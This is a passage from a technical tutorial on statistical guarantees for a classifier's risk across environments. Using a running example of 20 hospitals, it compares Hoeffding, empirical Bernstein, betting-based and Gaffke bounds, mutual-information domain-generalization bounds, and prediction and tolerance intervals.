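Of the constant 7/3, 1/3 comes from the original inequality and 2 from the uncertainty in the standard deviation. For the hospitals the two terms are 0.05 and 0.45, so the radius is 0.51, almost twice Hoeffding's. The radius is this large because the intermediate step only limits the standard deviation of the hospital error rates to 0.71, and no variable between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation above 0.5 anyway. With S at 0.09, the limit falls below 0.5 only when there are at least 45 hospitals.

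The second term shrinks in proportion to 1/K, faster than Hoeffding's 1/√K. If the sample variance stayed at 0.008, the empirical Bernstein radius would fall below Hoeffding's at about 80 environments. At 600 it would be 0.024, about half of Hoeffding's 0.050. The bound therefore suits a benchmark with hundreds of environments, but most evaluators have far fewer.

### Betting against a candidate value

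*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) obtains much better results from small samples by treating each possible value of L(w) as a game. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the average risk could be m = 0.40.

A gambler who believes that it is lower starts with a wealth of 1. Before each hospital's result arrives, the gambler chooses a bet λ ≥ 0. When the result X_k arrives, the gambler's wealth changes by the factor

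1 + λ(m − X_k).

The wealth therefore grows when a hospital's error rate is below 0.40 and shrinks when it is above 0.40. The bet may not exceed 1/(1 − m), so even an error rate of 1 cannot make the wealth negative. With λ = 1.4, a hospital with an error rate of 0.08 multiplies the wealth by 1.448, and one with an error rate of 0.44 multiplies it by 0.944.

If L(w) is 0.40, the game is fair. Each factor has an expected value of 1 whatever the bet, so the expected final wealth is also 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the final wealth reaches 20 is at most 5%. If L(w) is higher, the game is unfavourable and reaching 20 is even less likely. The evaluator can therefore rule out m whenever the final wealth is at least 20. In general, the threshold is 1/δ.

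The evaluator plays a separate game for every candidate m, using the same 20 results. The upper bound is the value above which every game ends with a wealth of at least 20. The bound fails only if the game for the true value of L(w) ends with a wealth of at least 20, which has probability at most 5%.

With a bet of 1.4 fixed in advance, the games end as follows:

| Candidate value of L(w) | Wealth after 20 hospitals | Ruled out? |
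|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 12.1 | No |
| 0.32 | 19.8 | No |
| 0.33 | 25.2 | Yes |
| 0.40 | 126 | Yes |

The wealth passes 20 just above m = 0.32, so the upper bound is about 0.32, compared with Hoeffding's 0.47.

Hoeffding's inequality corresponds to a game in which the factor is exp( λ(m − X_k) − λ²/8 ). Its expected value is usually below 1, because the deduction of λ²/8 is large enough for the worst possible variance. The gambler would finish that game with a wealth of only 4 at m = 0.40, too little to rule out that value of m. The betting method has no such deduction, so it benefits from a small variance without estimating it.

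The choice of bet affects the width of the bound but not its validity. On the hospital data, a bet of 0.5 would give an upper bound of 0.52, which is worse than Hoeffding's, and a bet of 1 would give 0.37. The largest permitted bet, 1/(1 − m), would give 0.316. With that bet, however, a single hospital with an error rate of 1 would reduce the wealth to zero in every game and leave the evaluator with no bound.

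Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend capping the bet at one half or three quarters of the maximum. The three-quarters bet gives an upper bound of 0.345 here, about 0.03 higher than the maximum bet gives. Below the cap, they set the bet from the variance of the results so far, with larger bets for smaller variances. With a variance of 0.008, their formula would give a bet above the maximum until the test had several hundred hospitals, so the bet would stay at the cap throughout a test of 20.

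Each bet may depend on earlier results but not on the result being bet on. This rule also lets the evaluator stop early. Ville's inequality, an extension of Markov's, implies that the wealth in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. To show that the average risk is below 0.40, the evaluator could test hospitals in random order and stop once the wealth in the corresponding game reached 20. At the example's average growth rate, this would take about 13 hospitals. The ordinary form of Hoeffding's inequality, by contrast, requires the evaluator to fix the number of hospitals beforehand.

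*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) explains why the betting method performs so well. It compares intervals by the limit of √K times their width as K grows. By this measure, the betting interval with suitable bets is at least as narrow as Bernstein's, which requires the true variance, and strictly narrower than Maurer and Pontil's.

### Gaffke's bound

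Norbert Gaffke proposed a method in 2005 that needs no choice of bet. Its validity remained a conjecture until Vlassis and Thomas proved it in July 2026.

To compute the upper bound for the hospitals, the method adds an artificial 21st hospital with an error rate of 1. It then draws 21 random weights that sum to 1, with every such set equally likely, and takes the weighted average of the 21 error rates. The upper bound is the 95th percentile of this average over many repetitions, which is 0.316 here. If every measured rate is 0 or 1, as with a single image per hospital, the method gives the Clopper–Pearson bound.

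*A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) proves that Gaffke's method never gives a weaker bound than a constant bet, even if the gambler picks the best constant bet for each candidate value after seeing all the results. Because Gaffke's method is valid, picking the bet afterward is valid too, even though the argument from Markov's inequality requires the gambler to choose it beforehand. The result applies only to constant bets and a number of environments fixed in advance, so it doesn't permit early stopping.

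For the hospitals, the all-in bet is the best constant bet in hindsight, and it gives the same 0.316. The interval in *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales* (2026), which has an explicit formula and always falls between the other two, also gives 0.316. The three agree in small tests with low error rates, but in larger tests Gaffke's bound should be tighter than the others.

The best direct comparison is in *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026), which computes coverage and average width for samples of up to 30 results, each equal to 0, ½ or 1. At a sample size of 30, Gaffke's two-sided 95% interval had an average width of 0.27, compared with 0.32 for the betting interval, 0.47 for Hoeffding's and 0.85 for the empirical Bernstein interval. At sample sizes of 5 and 10, the empirical Bernstein interval spanned the whole range from 0 to 1. Gaffke's endpoints have no simple formula,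 but Abraham's Python and R packages compute them in less than a millisecond.

Gaffke's bound leaves little room for improvement. Ming and colleagues show that a valid method can give a slightly narrower interval for some data, but they found no substantial improvement in typical applications. In large samples, the width of Gaffke's interval approaches that of the ordinary normal interval. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) adds that no valid bound that ranks the possible samples in the same order can improve on Gaffke's.

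### Rare bad environments

Even the best bound is far above the 0.235 from the t-interval. Most of the difference is unavoidable, because a sample of 20 hospitals can easily miss a rare kind of hospital where the classifier is useless.

Suppose the classifier makes no errors at any of the 20 hospitals, and the evaluator labels so many images at each that label noise disappears. The classifier could still fail completely at a share p of the hospitals on the register (1% in the earlier example) and make no errors at the rest. Its average risk would then be p, and the sample would include none of the failing hospitals with probability (1 − p)^20.

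Let U be the upper bound that a method reports after a perfect test. If U is below p, the method fails in this situation whenever the test is perfect, so it fails with probability at least (1 − p)^20. A valid 95% method must fail with probability at most 0.05. Since (1 − p)^20 exceeds 0.05 for every p below 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139, U must be at least 0.139 unless the method assumes something about which hospitals could exist.

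In general the limit is 1 − δ^(1/K), which is close to 3/K for 95% confidence. It does not depend on the number of images per hospital. Gaffke's method and the all-in bet reach this limit, so neither can be improved for a perfect test. Hoeffding's inequality would give 0.27 and the empirical Bernstein bound 0.45. An evaluator with good reason to rule out environment risks above 0.5 could halve the limit to 0.07, but that reason would have to come from outside the data.

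If a predictor has zero loss in every test environment, the sample variance is zero and the t-interval has zero width. This explains the t-interval's worst results in Abraham's comparison, where its coverage fell to 31% for some distributions at a sample size of 30. Coverage would be 31% if 1 result in 80 were a complete failure and the rest were perfect, because 69% of samples of 30 would then contain no failures and produce an interval from 0 to 0. With 20 hospitals and the same failure rate, coverage would be 22%.

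Shekhar and Ramdas extend the argument to imperfect results. They ask how far the mean can move before the new distribution becomes statistically distinguishable from the old one, as measured by relative entropy. Suppose the meta-distribution gave equal weight to the 20 error rates in the example. Their formula then implies that no 95% interval can be guaranteed to be narrower than 0.10. The distribution hardest to distinguish from the original has an average risk of 0.30. It gives most of its weight to the same 20 error rates but places about 12% on hospitals with an error rate of 1.

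An evaluator may well consider such hospitals implausible. The t-interval or a Bayesian model may then describe the evaluator's uncertainty better, but its accuracy depends on that judgement. The gap between 0.235 and 0.316 roughly measures how much the judgement affects the result.

### How many environments a guarantee needs

To find the number of environments for a desired radius, solve Hoeffding's formula for K:

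K = ln(1/δ) / (2r²).

A one-sided radius of 0.05 at 95% confidence requires 2.996/0.005, or about 600, environments. A two-sided interval with the same radius replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), which raises the number to 738. Halving the radius quadruples the number of environments required.

Methods that adapt to the variance need far fewer if the results turn out as they did at the 20 hospitals:

| One-sided radius | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Bernstein, variance known | All-in bet |
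|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 150 | 113 | 20 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 250 | 52 | 52 |
| 0.02 | 3,745 | 768 | 208 | 160 |

The evaluator can guarantee only the radii in Hoeffding's column before the test. The empirical Bernstein column assumes a sample variance of 0.008, and the last column assumes that further hospitals repeat the same 20 error rates in equal proportions. If the hospitals vary more than this, the adaptive methods still give valid bounds, but with larger radii. A sensible plan is to choose K from a pilot test and then compute Gaffke's bound, which can't be worse than the bound from the all-in bet.

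The all-in bet is a poor choice for very large tests. If the same error rates kept recurring, its upper bound would never fall below 0.205, however many hospitals the evaluator added. For the bound to approach the true mean, the gambler has to shrink the bets roughly in proportion to 1/√K as K grows.

Six hundred hospitals may be a large part of the register, or more than it contains. Hoeffding's inequality remains valid when the evaluator draws hospitals without replacement, but it doesn't account for each test leaving fewer hospitals unknown. Serfling's inequality accounts for this by multiplying the squared radius by 1 − (K − 1)/N, where N is the number of hospitals on the register. If N is 1,000 and label noise is negligible, a radius of 0.05 requires 376 hospitals instead of 600. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adapt the betting method to sampling without replacement and obtain tighter bounds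 than Serfling's.

The number of hospitals needed grows slowly with the number of predictors tested at them. Maurer and Pontil give the standard correction, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ) for M predictors. For a radius of 0.05, a bound that holds at once for 10 finished versions of the classifier, and therefore for whichever performs best, requires 1,060 hospitals, and one for 100 versions requires 1,521.

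Hoeffding's formula is a poor guide to how many images to label because it does not depend on n, the number of images per hospital. It gives the same advance guarantee for 600 hospitals with one image each as for 600 hospitals with 200 images each. If recruiting a hospital again costs as much as 100 labels, the cheapest plan that guarantees a radius of 0.05 would cost 60,600 units, about ten times as much as the test of 20 hospitals. Labelling more images per hospital tightens the bound only with a method that responds to the variance, such as Gaffke's or a well-chosen bet.

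## Bounds based on how much the environments differ

Hoeffding's inequality gives a test of 20 hospitals the same radius however much the hospitals differ. Dong and colleagues derived bounds that shrink as the environments become more alike. They measure the difference by how much one labelled example reveals about its environment. If images reveal their hospital even moderately well, these bounds are weaker than Hoeffding's. A version that uses only the classifier's losses gives the hospital test a radius of about 0.11, but the evaluator must already know how error rates vary between hospitals to use it.

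The theorems concern the test risk, L_T(w), which is the mean of the true environment risks at the K test environments:

L_T(w) = ( L_{D_1}(w) + … + L_{D_K}(w) ) / K.

The test estimate would converge to this number if the evaluator labelled more and more images at the same 20 hospitals. The radii below are two-sided and, unless stated otherwise, hold at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's radius for 20 hospitals is 0.30.

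### Mutual information as a measure of shift

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

KL(P ‖ Q) = E[ ln( P(z)/Q(z) ) ], where z ~ P.

It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and it has no upper limit. Its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Let Z = (X, Y) be an image with its label. Its pooled distribution, P_Z, results from drawing a hospital from the meta-distribution and then one labelled image from that hospital. Write KL_d for the divergence of hospital d's own distribution from the pooled one. The mutual information between example and environment is the average of this divergence over hospitals:

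I(Z; D) = E[ KL_D ], where D ~ ν.

The mutual information I(Z; D) equals the average reduction in uncertainty about the hospital after seeing one labelled image. It is zero if all hospitals have the same distribution. If there are 20 equally likely hospitals and every image carries its hospital's stamp, each image is 20 times as probable at its own hospital as in the pool. Every KL_d, and therefore I(Z; D), is then ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. For 1,000 such hospitals, I(Z; D) would be about 6.9 nats.

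The chain rule for mutual information splits this quantity in two:

I(Z; D) = I(X; D) + I(Y; D | X).

The first term is the covariate shift, the variation in the images, such as differences between scanners or patient populations. The second is the concept shift, the variation in how labels depend on images, such as differences in labelling habits. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021) used this split in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* for a variable that marks data as training or test. Dong and colleagues extended it to any collection of environments.

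The earlier example of a hospital with the same images as hospital 1 but swapped labels is pure concept shift. If the lottery contained only these two hospitals, and the image determined the label at each, the covariate shift would be zero and the concept shift would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

Concept shift also limits how good any predictor can be. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy, which penalises a predictor according to the probability it gave the correct label, and suppose the image and hospital together determine the label. Dong and colleagues show that the average risk is then at least I(Y; D | X). For the two hospitals above, this lower bound is ln 2, the same risk as giving each of the two labels probability 1/2.

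### From divergence to a bound

The main result for test environments, Theorem 11 in the paper, requires a sub-Gaussian loss. A random variable V is σ-sub-Gaussian if, for every number ρ,

E[ exp( ρ(V − E[V]) ) ] ≤ exp( ρ²σ²/2 ).

This means that large deviations are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Every loss between 0 and 1 satisfies the condition with σ = 1/2, which is the inequality used to prove Hoeffding's bound.

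The proof begins with the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which implies that for any function g with finite expectations,

KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ E_P[g] − ln E_Q[e^g].

Take P to be the distribution at hospital d, Q the pooled distribution and g the loss multiplied by ρ. Under P, the mean loss is L_d(w). Under Q it is L(w), and the sub-Gaussian condition limits the logarithm to ρL(w) + ρ²σ²/2. Therefore

KL_d ≥ ρ( L_d(w) − L(w) ) − ρ²σ²/2.

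The right-hand side is largest at ρ = (L_d(w) − L(w))/σ². Inserting this value and rearranging gives

|L_d(w) − L(w)| ≤ σ √(2 KL_d).

A hospital's risk can therefore be far from the average only if its data differ substantially from the pool. Averaging over hospitals, and using the fact that the mean of a square root is at most the square root of the mean, gives E|L_D(w) − L(w)| ≤ σ√(2 I(Z; D)). The same limit applies to the expected error of L_T(w), because the error of a mean is at most the mean of the individual errors. Markov's inequality then gives Theorem 11:

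P( |L_T(w) − L(w)| ≥ ε ) ≤ (σ/ε) √(2 I(Z; D)).

The expression resembles a standard bound on overfitting, which *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) reviews. That bound uses the mutual information between the learned predictor and its training examples. In Theorem 11, the predictor is fixed, and the mutual information is between the data and the environment.

Theorem 11 requires only that each test hospital come from the meta-distribution; the hospitals need not be independent of one another. But the bound is very weak. For an error rate, its radius at confidence 1 − δ is √(I(Z; D)/2)/δ, which at 95% confidence is below 1 only if the mutual information is below 0.005 nats.

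### Squaring first, and adding independence

A small change to the proof gives a better bound under the same assumptions. Squaring the inequality for one hospital before averaging gives

τ² = E[ (L_D(w) − L(w))² ] ≤ 2σ² I(Z; D).

The squared error of a mean is at most the mean of the squared errors, so this also limits the expected squared error of L_T(w), even if the hospitals are dependent. Markov's inequality, applied to the squared error, gives

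P( |L_T(w) − L(w)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2σ² I(Z; D) / ε².

The right-hand side is the square of the bound in Theorem 11, so the new bound is tighter whenever the old one is below 1 and therefore nontrivial. For example, when I(Z; D) = 0.02, the radius falls from 2 to 0.45.

If the test environments are independent, the variance of their mean is τ²/K, and Chebyshev's inequality gives Theorem 18:

P( |L_T(w) − L(w)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2σ² I(Z; D) / (Kε²).

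For 20 hospitals and I(Z; D) = 0.02, the radius is now 0.10, a third of Hoeffding's.

Everything in Theorem 18 depends on the variance limit, which for losses between 0 and 1 is I(Z; D)/2. Such losses can't produce a between-environment variance above 1/4 in any case, so the limit is useful only if the mutual information is below half a nat. Beating Hoeffding's inequality is harder. Setting the two radii equal shows that Theorem 18 is better only when

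I(Z; D) < δ ln(2/δ).

The threshold is 0.18 nats at 95% confidence and 0.05 at 99%, regardless of the number of hospitals. For the stamped images from 20 hospitals, Theorem 18 gives a vacuous radius of 1.22.

### How large the shift is likely to be

Scanners and laboratory procedures leave traces in real images that a classifier can learn to recognise. An evaluator can look for these traces by training a second classifier to predict the hospital from the image. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) includes a test of this kind, which predicts an image's medical centre from the three images with the most similar features.

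Fano's inequality converts the accuracy of such a classifier into a lower bound on the mutual information. With 20 equally likely hospitals, guessing is right 5% of the time. An accuracy of 23% is enough to show that Hoeffding's bound is better than Theorem 18's at 95% confidence. An accuracy of 38% implies that the mutual information exceeds 0.5 nats, and an accuracy of 90% implies that it is at least 2.4 nats.

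Low accuracy doesn't establish the opposite, because a better classifier might find more traces. Theorem 18 requires an upper limit on I(Z; D), which is hard to obtain for high-dimensional data. Dong and colleagues prove that when the number of dimensions exceeds the number of data points by more than one, infinitely many distributions give the observed sample the same probability density. The image network in their experiments produces 2,048 features per image, while each hospital in the running example supplied 200 images.

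Published estimates of these shifts can be far off. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) estimates shifts between environments in eight real tabular datasets. For a hospital readmission dataset, it reports a covariate shift of 0.10 and a concept shift of 2.03, which add up to 2.13. By the chain rule, this sum should equal I(Y; D) + I(X; D | Y), but the paper's estimates of those two terms add up to only 0.18. The two sums differ by more than 1.5 in seven of the eight datasets. The readmission estimate of 2.03 is also too high to be correct, because the label is binary and the true concept shift cannot exceed 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

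Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the discrepancy, because Reddy and colleagues got almost the same values from ten random subsets of 40,000 records. They used the estimates to argue that several kinds of shift occur together, not to bound a risk. With a mutual information of 0.18, the bound in Theorem 18 would have roughly the same radius as Hoeffding's, but with 2.13 it would be vacuous.

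### Measuring how far the data move

KL divergence depends on how well one can tell two distributions apart, regardless of whether the difference is large or small. The Wasserstein distance, W, is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the examples of one distribution to turn it into the other. Theorem 20 uses it for losses that change gradually. If c measures the distance between examples, the loss must satisfy |ℓ(z) − ℓ(z′)| ≤ β c(z, z′) for some constant β. A hospital's risk then differs from the average by at most β times its Wasserstein distance from the pool, and

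P( |L_T(w) − L(w)| ≥ ε ) ≤ β² E[ W²(P_{Z|D}, P_Z) ] / (Kε²).

The theorem as printed does not list independence among its conditions, but the factor 1/K requires it, as in Theorem 18.

Suppose 20 hospitals have identical patients and procedures, and each hospital's stamp moves an image a distance of at most 0.05. Two copies of an image with different hospitals' stamps are then at most 0.10 apart, so W is at most 0.10. With β = 1, the between-environment variance is at most 0.01 and the radius is 0.10, although the mutual information is still ln 20.

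The error rate doesn't satisfy the condition on the loss under any ordinary distance between images, because a tiny change can move an image across the classifier's decision boundary and make the loss jump from 0 to 1. An evaluator could use a smoother loss, or could set the distance between any two different examples to 1. With that distance, W is the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. For the stamped images it is 0.95, which gives a weak upper bound of 0.90 on the variance.

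### The high-probability version

The radius from Theorem 18 grows in proportion to 1/√δ. Theorem 25 aims to replace this with a logarithm, as in Hoeffding's inequality. For any fixed λ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|L_T(w) − L(w)| ≤ (1/K) Σ_k √( (2σ²/λ) ( KL_{D_k} + ln( K/(δ√(1−λ)) ) ) ).

This is an average of K terms, one for each test environment, so it does not shrink as environments are added, and it grows slowly because K also appears inside the logarithm. Even if all hospitals had the same distribution, the best choice of λ would give a radius of 1.52 for one hospital and 1.98 for 20. With three or more environments, the bound for an error rate is vacuous at every confidence level. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term keeps the bound from reaching zero when the divergences vanish, unlike the bound in Theorem 11.

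The proof loses precision in two places. First, it bounds the error at each hospital separately, so hospitals above and below the average cannot offset each other, and it requires all K bounds to hold at once. Second, it uses the squared difference between L(w) and the loss on a single image, which is large even when the hospitals are identical because a single loss is either 0 or 1.

The probability statement is in fact unnecessary. The proof of Theorem 11 had already established that |L_d(w) − L(w)| ≤ σ√(2 KL_d) for every hospital, without exception. Averaging this over the test hospitals gives

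|L_T(w) − L(w)| ≤ (1/K) Σ_k σ √(2 KL_{D_k})

with certainty. This is always smaller than the bound in Theorem 25, which adds a positive logarithm and divides by a number below 1.

Bernstein's inequality is a better way to get a logarithmic dependence on the failure probability. It works with any upper bound on the variance, so an evaluator can use I(Z; D)/2. With 20 independent hospitals, I(Z; D) = 0.02 and 99.9% confidence, the radius is 0.21, compared with 0.71 from Theorem 18 and 0.44 from Hoeffding's inequality.

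*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines a measure of how much the environments differ with a bound that does shrink as environments are added. The measure, C, uses the ratio of each environment's probability density to the pooled density. C is the largest mean squared ratio among the environments, so it equals 1 when all environments are identical and 20 for the stamped images. The bound also uses κ, a lower limit on the curvature of the space in which the predictor represents its inputs. For a normal distribution, κ is one divided by the variance, so a high κ means the representations are tightly concentrated.

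They state the result for training environments and assume that there is no concept shift. Applied to a single fixed predictor, it limits the probability that L_T(w) falls short of L(w) by ε or more to

2 exp( −Kκε² / (4(C − 1)) ).

Hoeffding's exponent is −2Kε², so the new exponent is better only if the curvature κ exceeds 8(C − 1), which is 152 for the stamped images.

### Replacing the images with their losses

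Most of what distinguishes one hospital's images from another's has no effect on whether the classifier labels them correctly. Dong and colleagues therefore propose a bound that uses the mutual information between the environment and the loss, I(ℓ; D). For losses between 0 and M,

P( |L_T(w) − L(w)| ≥ ε ) ≤ M² I(ℓ; D) / (2ε²).

The proof is the same, except that the distribution of the loss replaces the distribution of the data. If the environments are independent, the right-hand side can again be divided by K, a factor the printed version omits. Similar substitutions have become common in research on overfitting, and *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) states that they make bounds tighter and easier to compute.

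The new bound is never looser than the one based on images, because the loss is a function of the labelled image, and by the data-processing inequality no function of the data carries more information about the hospital than the data do. When the risk is an error rate, the loss has only two possible values, so I(ℓ; D) is at most ln 2, however many hospitals there are and however distinctive their images.

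It is also easy to compute. Let h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) be the entropy of a loss that equals 1 with probability p. Then

I(ℓ; D) = h( L(w) ) − E[ h( L_D(w) ) ].

If the meta-distribution gave equal weight to the 20 measured error rates, the entropy at the mean rate of 0.20 would be 0.5004 nats and the average of the 20 entropies would be 0.4777 nats. The difference of 0.023 nats limits the between-environment variance to at most 0.011, reasonably close to the actual variance of the 20 rates, 0.0076.

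The choice of data or losses changes the radii as follows:

| Bound | Needs independent hospitals? | Radius from stamped images (3.0 nats) | Radius from losses (0.023 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 11 | No | 24.5 | 2.13 |
| Squared deviation | No | 5.47 | 0.48 |
| Theorem 18 | Yes | 1.22 | 0.11 |
| Theorem 25, best λ | No | 2.35 | 1.99 |
| Hoeffding | Yes | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The figure of 0.11 still leaves out label noise, because the theorems concern true environment risks. With n images per hospital, noise adds at most σ²/(Kn) to the variance of the test estimate, so the corrected bound is

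P( |L̂(w) − L(w)| ≥ ε ) ≤ ( 2σ² I(ℓ; D) + σ²/n ) / (Kε²).

Label noise in the measured error rates accounts for about 0.002 of the 0.023 nats, so a second correction is needed in the opposite direction. After both corrections, the radius is again 0.11.

A more serious problem is that the evaluator does not know I(ℓ; D). The value of 0.023 was estimated from the same 20 hospitals that supplied the test estimate, so the radius of 0.11 is not a guarantee. If the classifier had made no errors at any of them, the estimated mutual information and the radius from Theorem 18 would both be zero. But a guaranteed upper bound can't be below 0.139 after a perfect test of 20 hospitals.

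Knowing the true value of I(ℓ; D) would not help much either, because calculating it for an error rate requires the distribution of environment risks, which also determines τ². The variance is never larger than the limit derived from the mutual information. Chebyshev's inequality gives a radius of 0.087 with the variance of 0.0076, compared with 0.11 from the losses.

### What the bounds offer that Hoeffding's does not

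Hoeffding's radius does not depend on how much the environments differ, which is the cause of the error. The mutual information bounds fall to zero as the environments become identical, and they can also apply to dependent environments. If some of the 20 hospitals share an owner, Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies, but the squared version of Theorem 11 does. The radius in that version does not shrink as hospitals are added, however, because without independence the additional hospitals might repeat the same information.

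Another advantage of the mutual information I(Z; D) is that it does not depend on the predictor. If a benchmark's organiser could show that it was at most 0.1 nats, then with 20 independent environments Theorem 18 would give every submitted classifier a radius of 0.22 before it was tested. The 95% confidence would apply to each fixed classifier separately. I(ℓ; D) gives no such guarantee in advance because each classifier has its own losses.

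A developer can influence the shift as well as measure it. Many classifiers first convert an image into a representation R, a list of numbers, and predict the label from R. The representation can't contain more information about the hospital than the image does, and a developer can train the first step to remove some of that information. Dong and colleagues use this to argue for making representations similar across environments. A developer can measure the remaining covariate shift, I(R; D), from images without labels.

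Their bound based on covariate shift alone, Theorem 12, has to allow for the missing labels. It applies to losses, such as the error rate, that behave like distances. For losses between 0 and 1 it states that

P( L_T(w) − L(w) ≥ ε ) ≤ (1/ε) √( I(R; D)/2 ) + 2L*/ε,

where L* is the lowest average risk that any classifier could achieve from the representation. The proof also covers underestimates of the risk, which usually matter more. Even with no covariate shift, a radius of 0.10 at 95% confidence requires L* to be at most 0.0025.

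Theorem 19, another version for independent environments, is less demanding because it adds the allowance for missing labels to the radius instead of dividing the allowance by ε. The allowance is the smallest possible sum of a classifier's average risk and its test risk. If the best classifier had an error rate of 0.05 both on average and at the test hospitals, the radius would increase by about 0.10.

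In either version, removing information about the hospital helps only if the representation keeps the information needed for diagnosis. A representation that is the same for every image has no covariate shift, but even the best classifier built on it gives every patient the same diagnosis.

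## From the average to the next environment

Testing more hospitals makes the estimate of the average risk more precise but does not reduce the variation between hospitals. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.16 to 0.24, and 12 of the 20 measured error rates lie outside it. With 2,000 hospitals and the same variance, the interval would run from 0.196 to 0.204, but the hospitals' true error rates would still have a standard deviation of about 0.085. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* warns that researchers sometimes mistake the confidence interval, which measures only the precision of the mean, for a measure of variation.

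A hospital director about to adopt the classifier needs an upper limit on L_D(w) for one new draw from the meta-distribution. At a level of about 95%, the limits below range from 0.36, if error rates are normally distributed, to 0.57, if the evaluator knows only their mean and variance.

The 95% can refer to different things. It can be the probability that the next hospital falls within the limit, treating the population's mean and variance as known. It can be the confidence level, over repeated draws of the test sample, of a statement about the share of all hospitals above some error rate. Or it can be the probability that the limit holds when both the 20 test hospitals and the next one are drawn afresh. In that last case, an unlucky test sample may give a limit that far more than 5% of hospitals exceed.

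### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a new observation, not a mean. Suppose the next hospital also supplies 200 labelled images. Its measured error rate and the test estimate both differ from L(w), with variances that S² and S²/K estimate. If the measured rates are normally distributed, the interval is

L̂(w) ± t · S √(1 + 1/K),

with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For the 20 hospitals it is 0.20 ± 0.19, or 0.01 to 0.39. With 2,000 hospitals it would still run from 0.025 to 0.375, because the 1 under the root does not shrink. The one-sided upper limit for 20 hospitals is 0.36.

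The corresponding interval for the next hospital's true risk leaves out that hospital's label noise. Meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from several studies, has a standard formula for it, which Higgins and co-authors proposed in 2009 and *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* sets out:

L̂(w) ± t √( τ² + SE² ).

SE is the standard error of the mean, τ² is an estimate, and t has K − 2 degrees of freedom. The resulting interval is 0.02 to 0.38. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) see no convincing theoretical basis for K − 2, but with 20 hospitals the choice of degrees of freedom changes t only from 2.09 to 2.10.

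Medical researchers use these intervals to judge whether a clinical prediction model will work in a new place. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, examined QRISK2, which estimates a patient's risk of developing cardiovascular disease within 10 years. They measured the C statistic, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops the disease than to a random patient who does not. Across 364 general practices, the average was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833. The prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88, about 17 times as wide as the confidence interval.

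Their other example, a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, is less reassuring. Across 12 studies, its average ratio of predicted to actual cases was almost perfect at 1.02, with a confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.32. But the prediction interval was 0.38 to 2.72, so in a new population the model might predict well under half the true number of cases, or nearly three times the true number. Riley and colleagues report that the model was deemed inadequate despite its average.

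The normal assumption fits the 20 hospitals poorly. The interval extends down to 0.01, although no hospital has an error rate below 0.08, and it excludes the hospital at 0.44. *Prediction of incident atrial fibrillation in community-based electronic health records* handles skewed C statistics by analysing them on the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), and transforming the results back. Applied to the hospitals' measured error rates, this method gives an interval of 0.07 to 0.43. The "ensemble" method of Wang and Lee, which Mátrai and colleagues include in their comparison, moves the measured rates towards the mean until their variance matches τ² and then takes quantiles. It gives an interval of about 0.09 to 0.39 for the true risks.

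The coverage of all these intervals is an average over both the test sample and the next hospital. A published 95% interval covers 95% of the true effects only on average over repeated meta-analyses, and Mátrai and colleagues object to the common reading that each interval does so. When studies are few, the distribution of coverage is skewed, with many intervals covering nearly all the true effects and a minority covering much less. For normally distributed error rates and K = 20, about six tests in ten would produce an interval that covers at least 95% of hospitals, but one in ten would produce one that covers less than 90%.

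An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that the interval covers at least 95% of hospitals needs a tolerance interval. Under normality, this interval multiplies S by 2.75 instead of 2.14 and runs from 0 to 0.45.

### When only the mean and variance are known

Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's, also applies to a single environment. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, use it to move from average risk to the risk in one unseen domain. With probability at least 1 − κ over the next environment,

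L_D(w) ≤ L(w) + τ √( (1 − κ)/κ ).

For κ = 0.05 the square root is 4.36, so the limit is 0.20 + 4.36 × 0.085 = 0.57. If the error rates were normally distributed, the multiplier would be 1.64 and the limit 0.34. The first limit is larger because it allows for a distribution of any shape. If 95% of hospitals had an error rate of 0.18 and the other 5% had 0.57, the mean and variance would match the example, so no smaller limit can hold for every distribution with that mean and variance.

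This probability does not depend on the test sample, because the inequality treats L(w) and τ² as known. Replacing them with estimates removes the guarantee. If the average risk and τ² were at the upper ends of their separate 95% intervals, 0.24 and 0.016, the limit would be 0.79.

Li and colleagues also give a version that needs no variance. A risk between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so its variance is at most its mean. If A is an upper bound on L(w) that holds with confidence 1 − 2δ, then

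L_D(w) ≤ A + √( A(1 − κ)/κ )

with probability at least 1 − (2δ + κ). This probability covers both the sample behind A and the next environment. Even if the evaluator knew that L(w) was exactly 0.20, the limit would be 2.15, which is vacuous.

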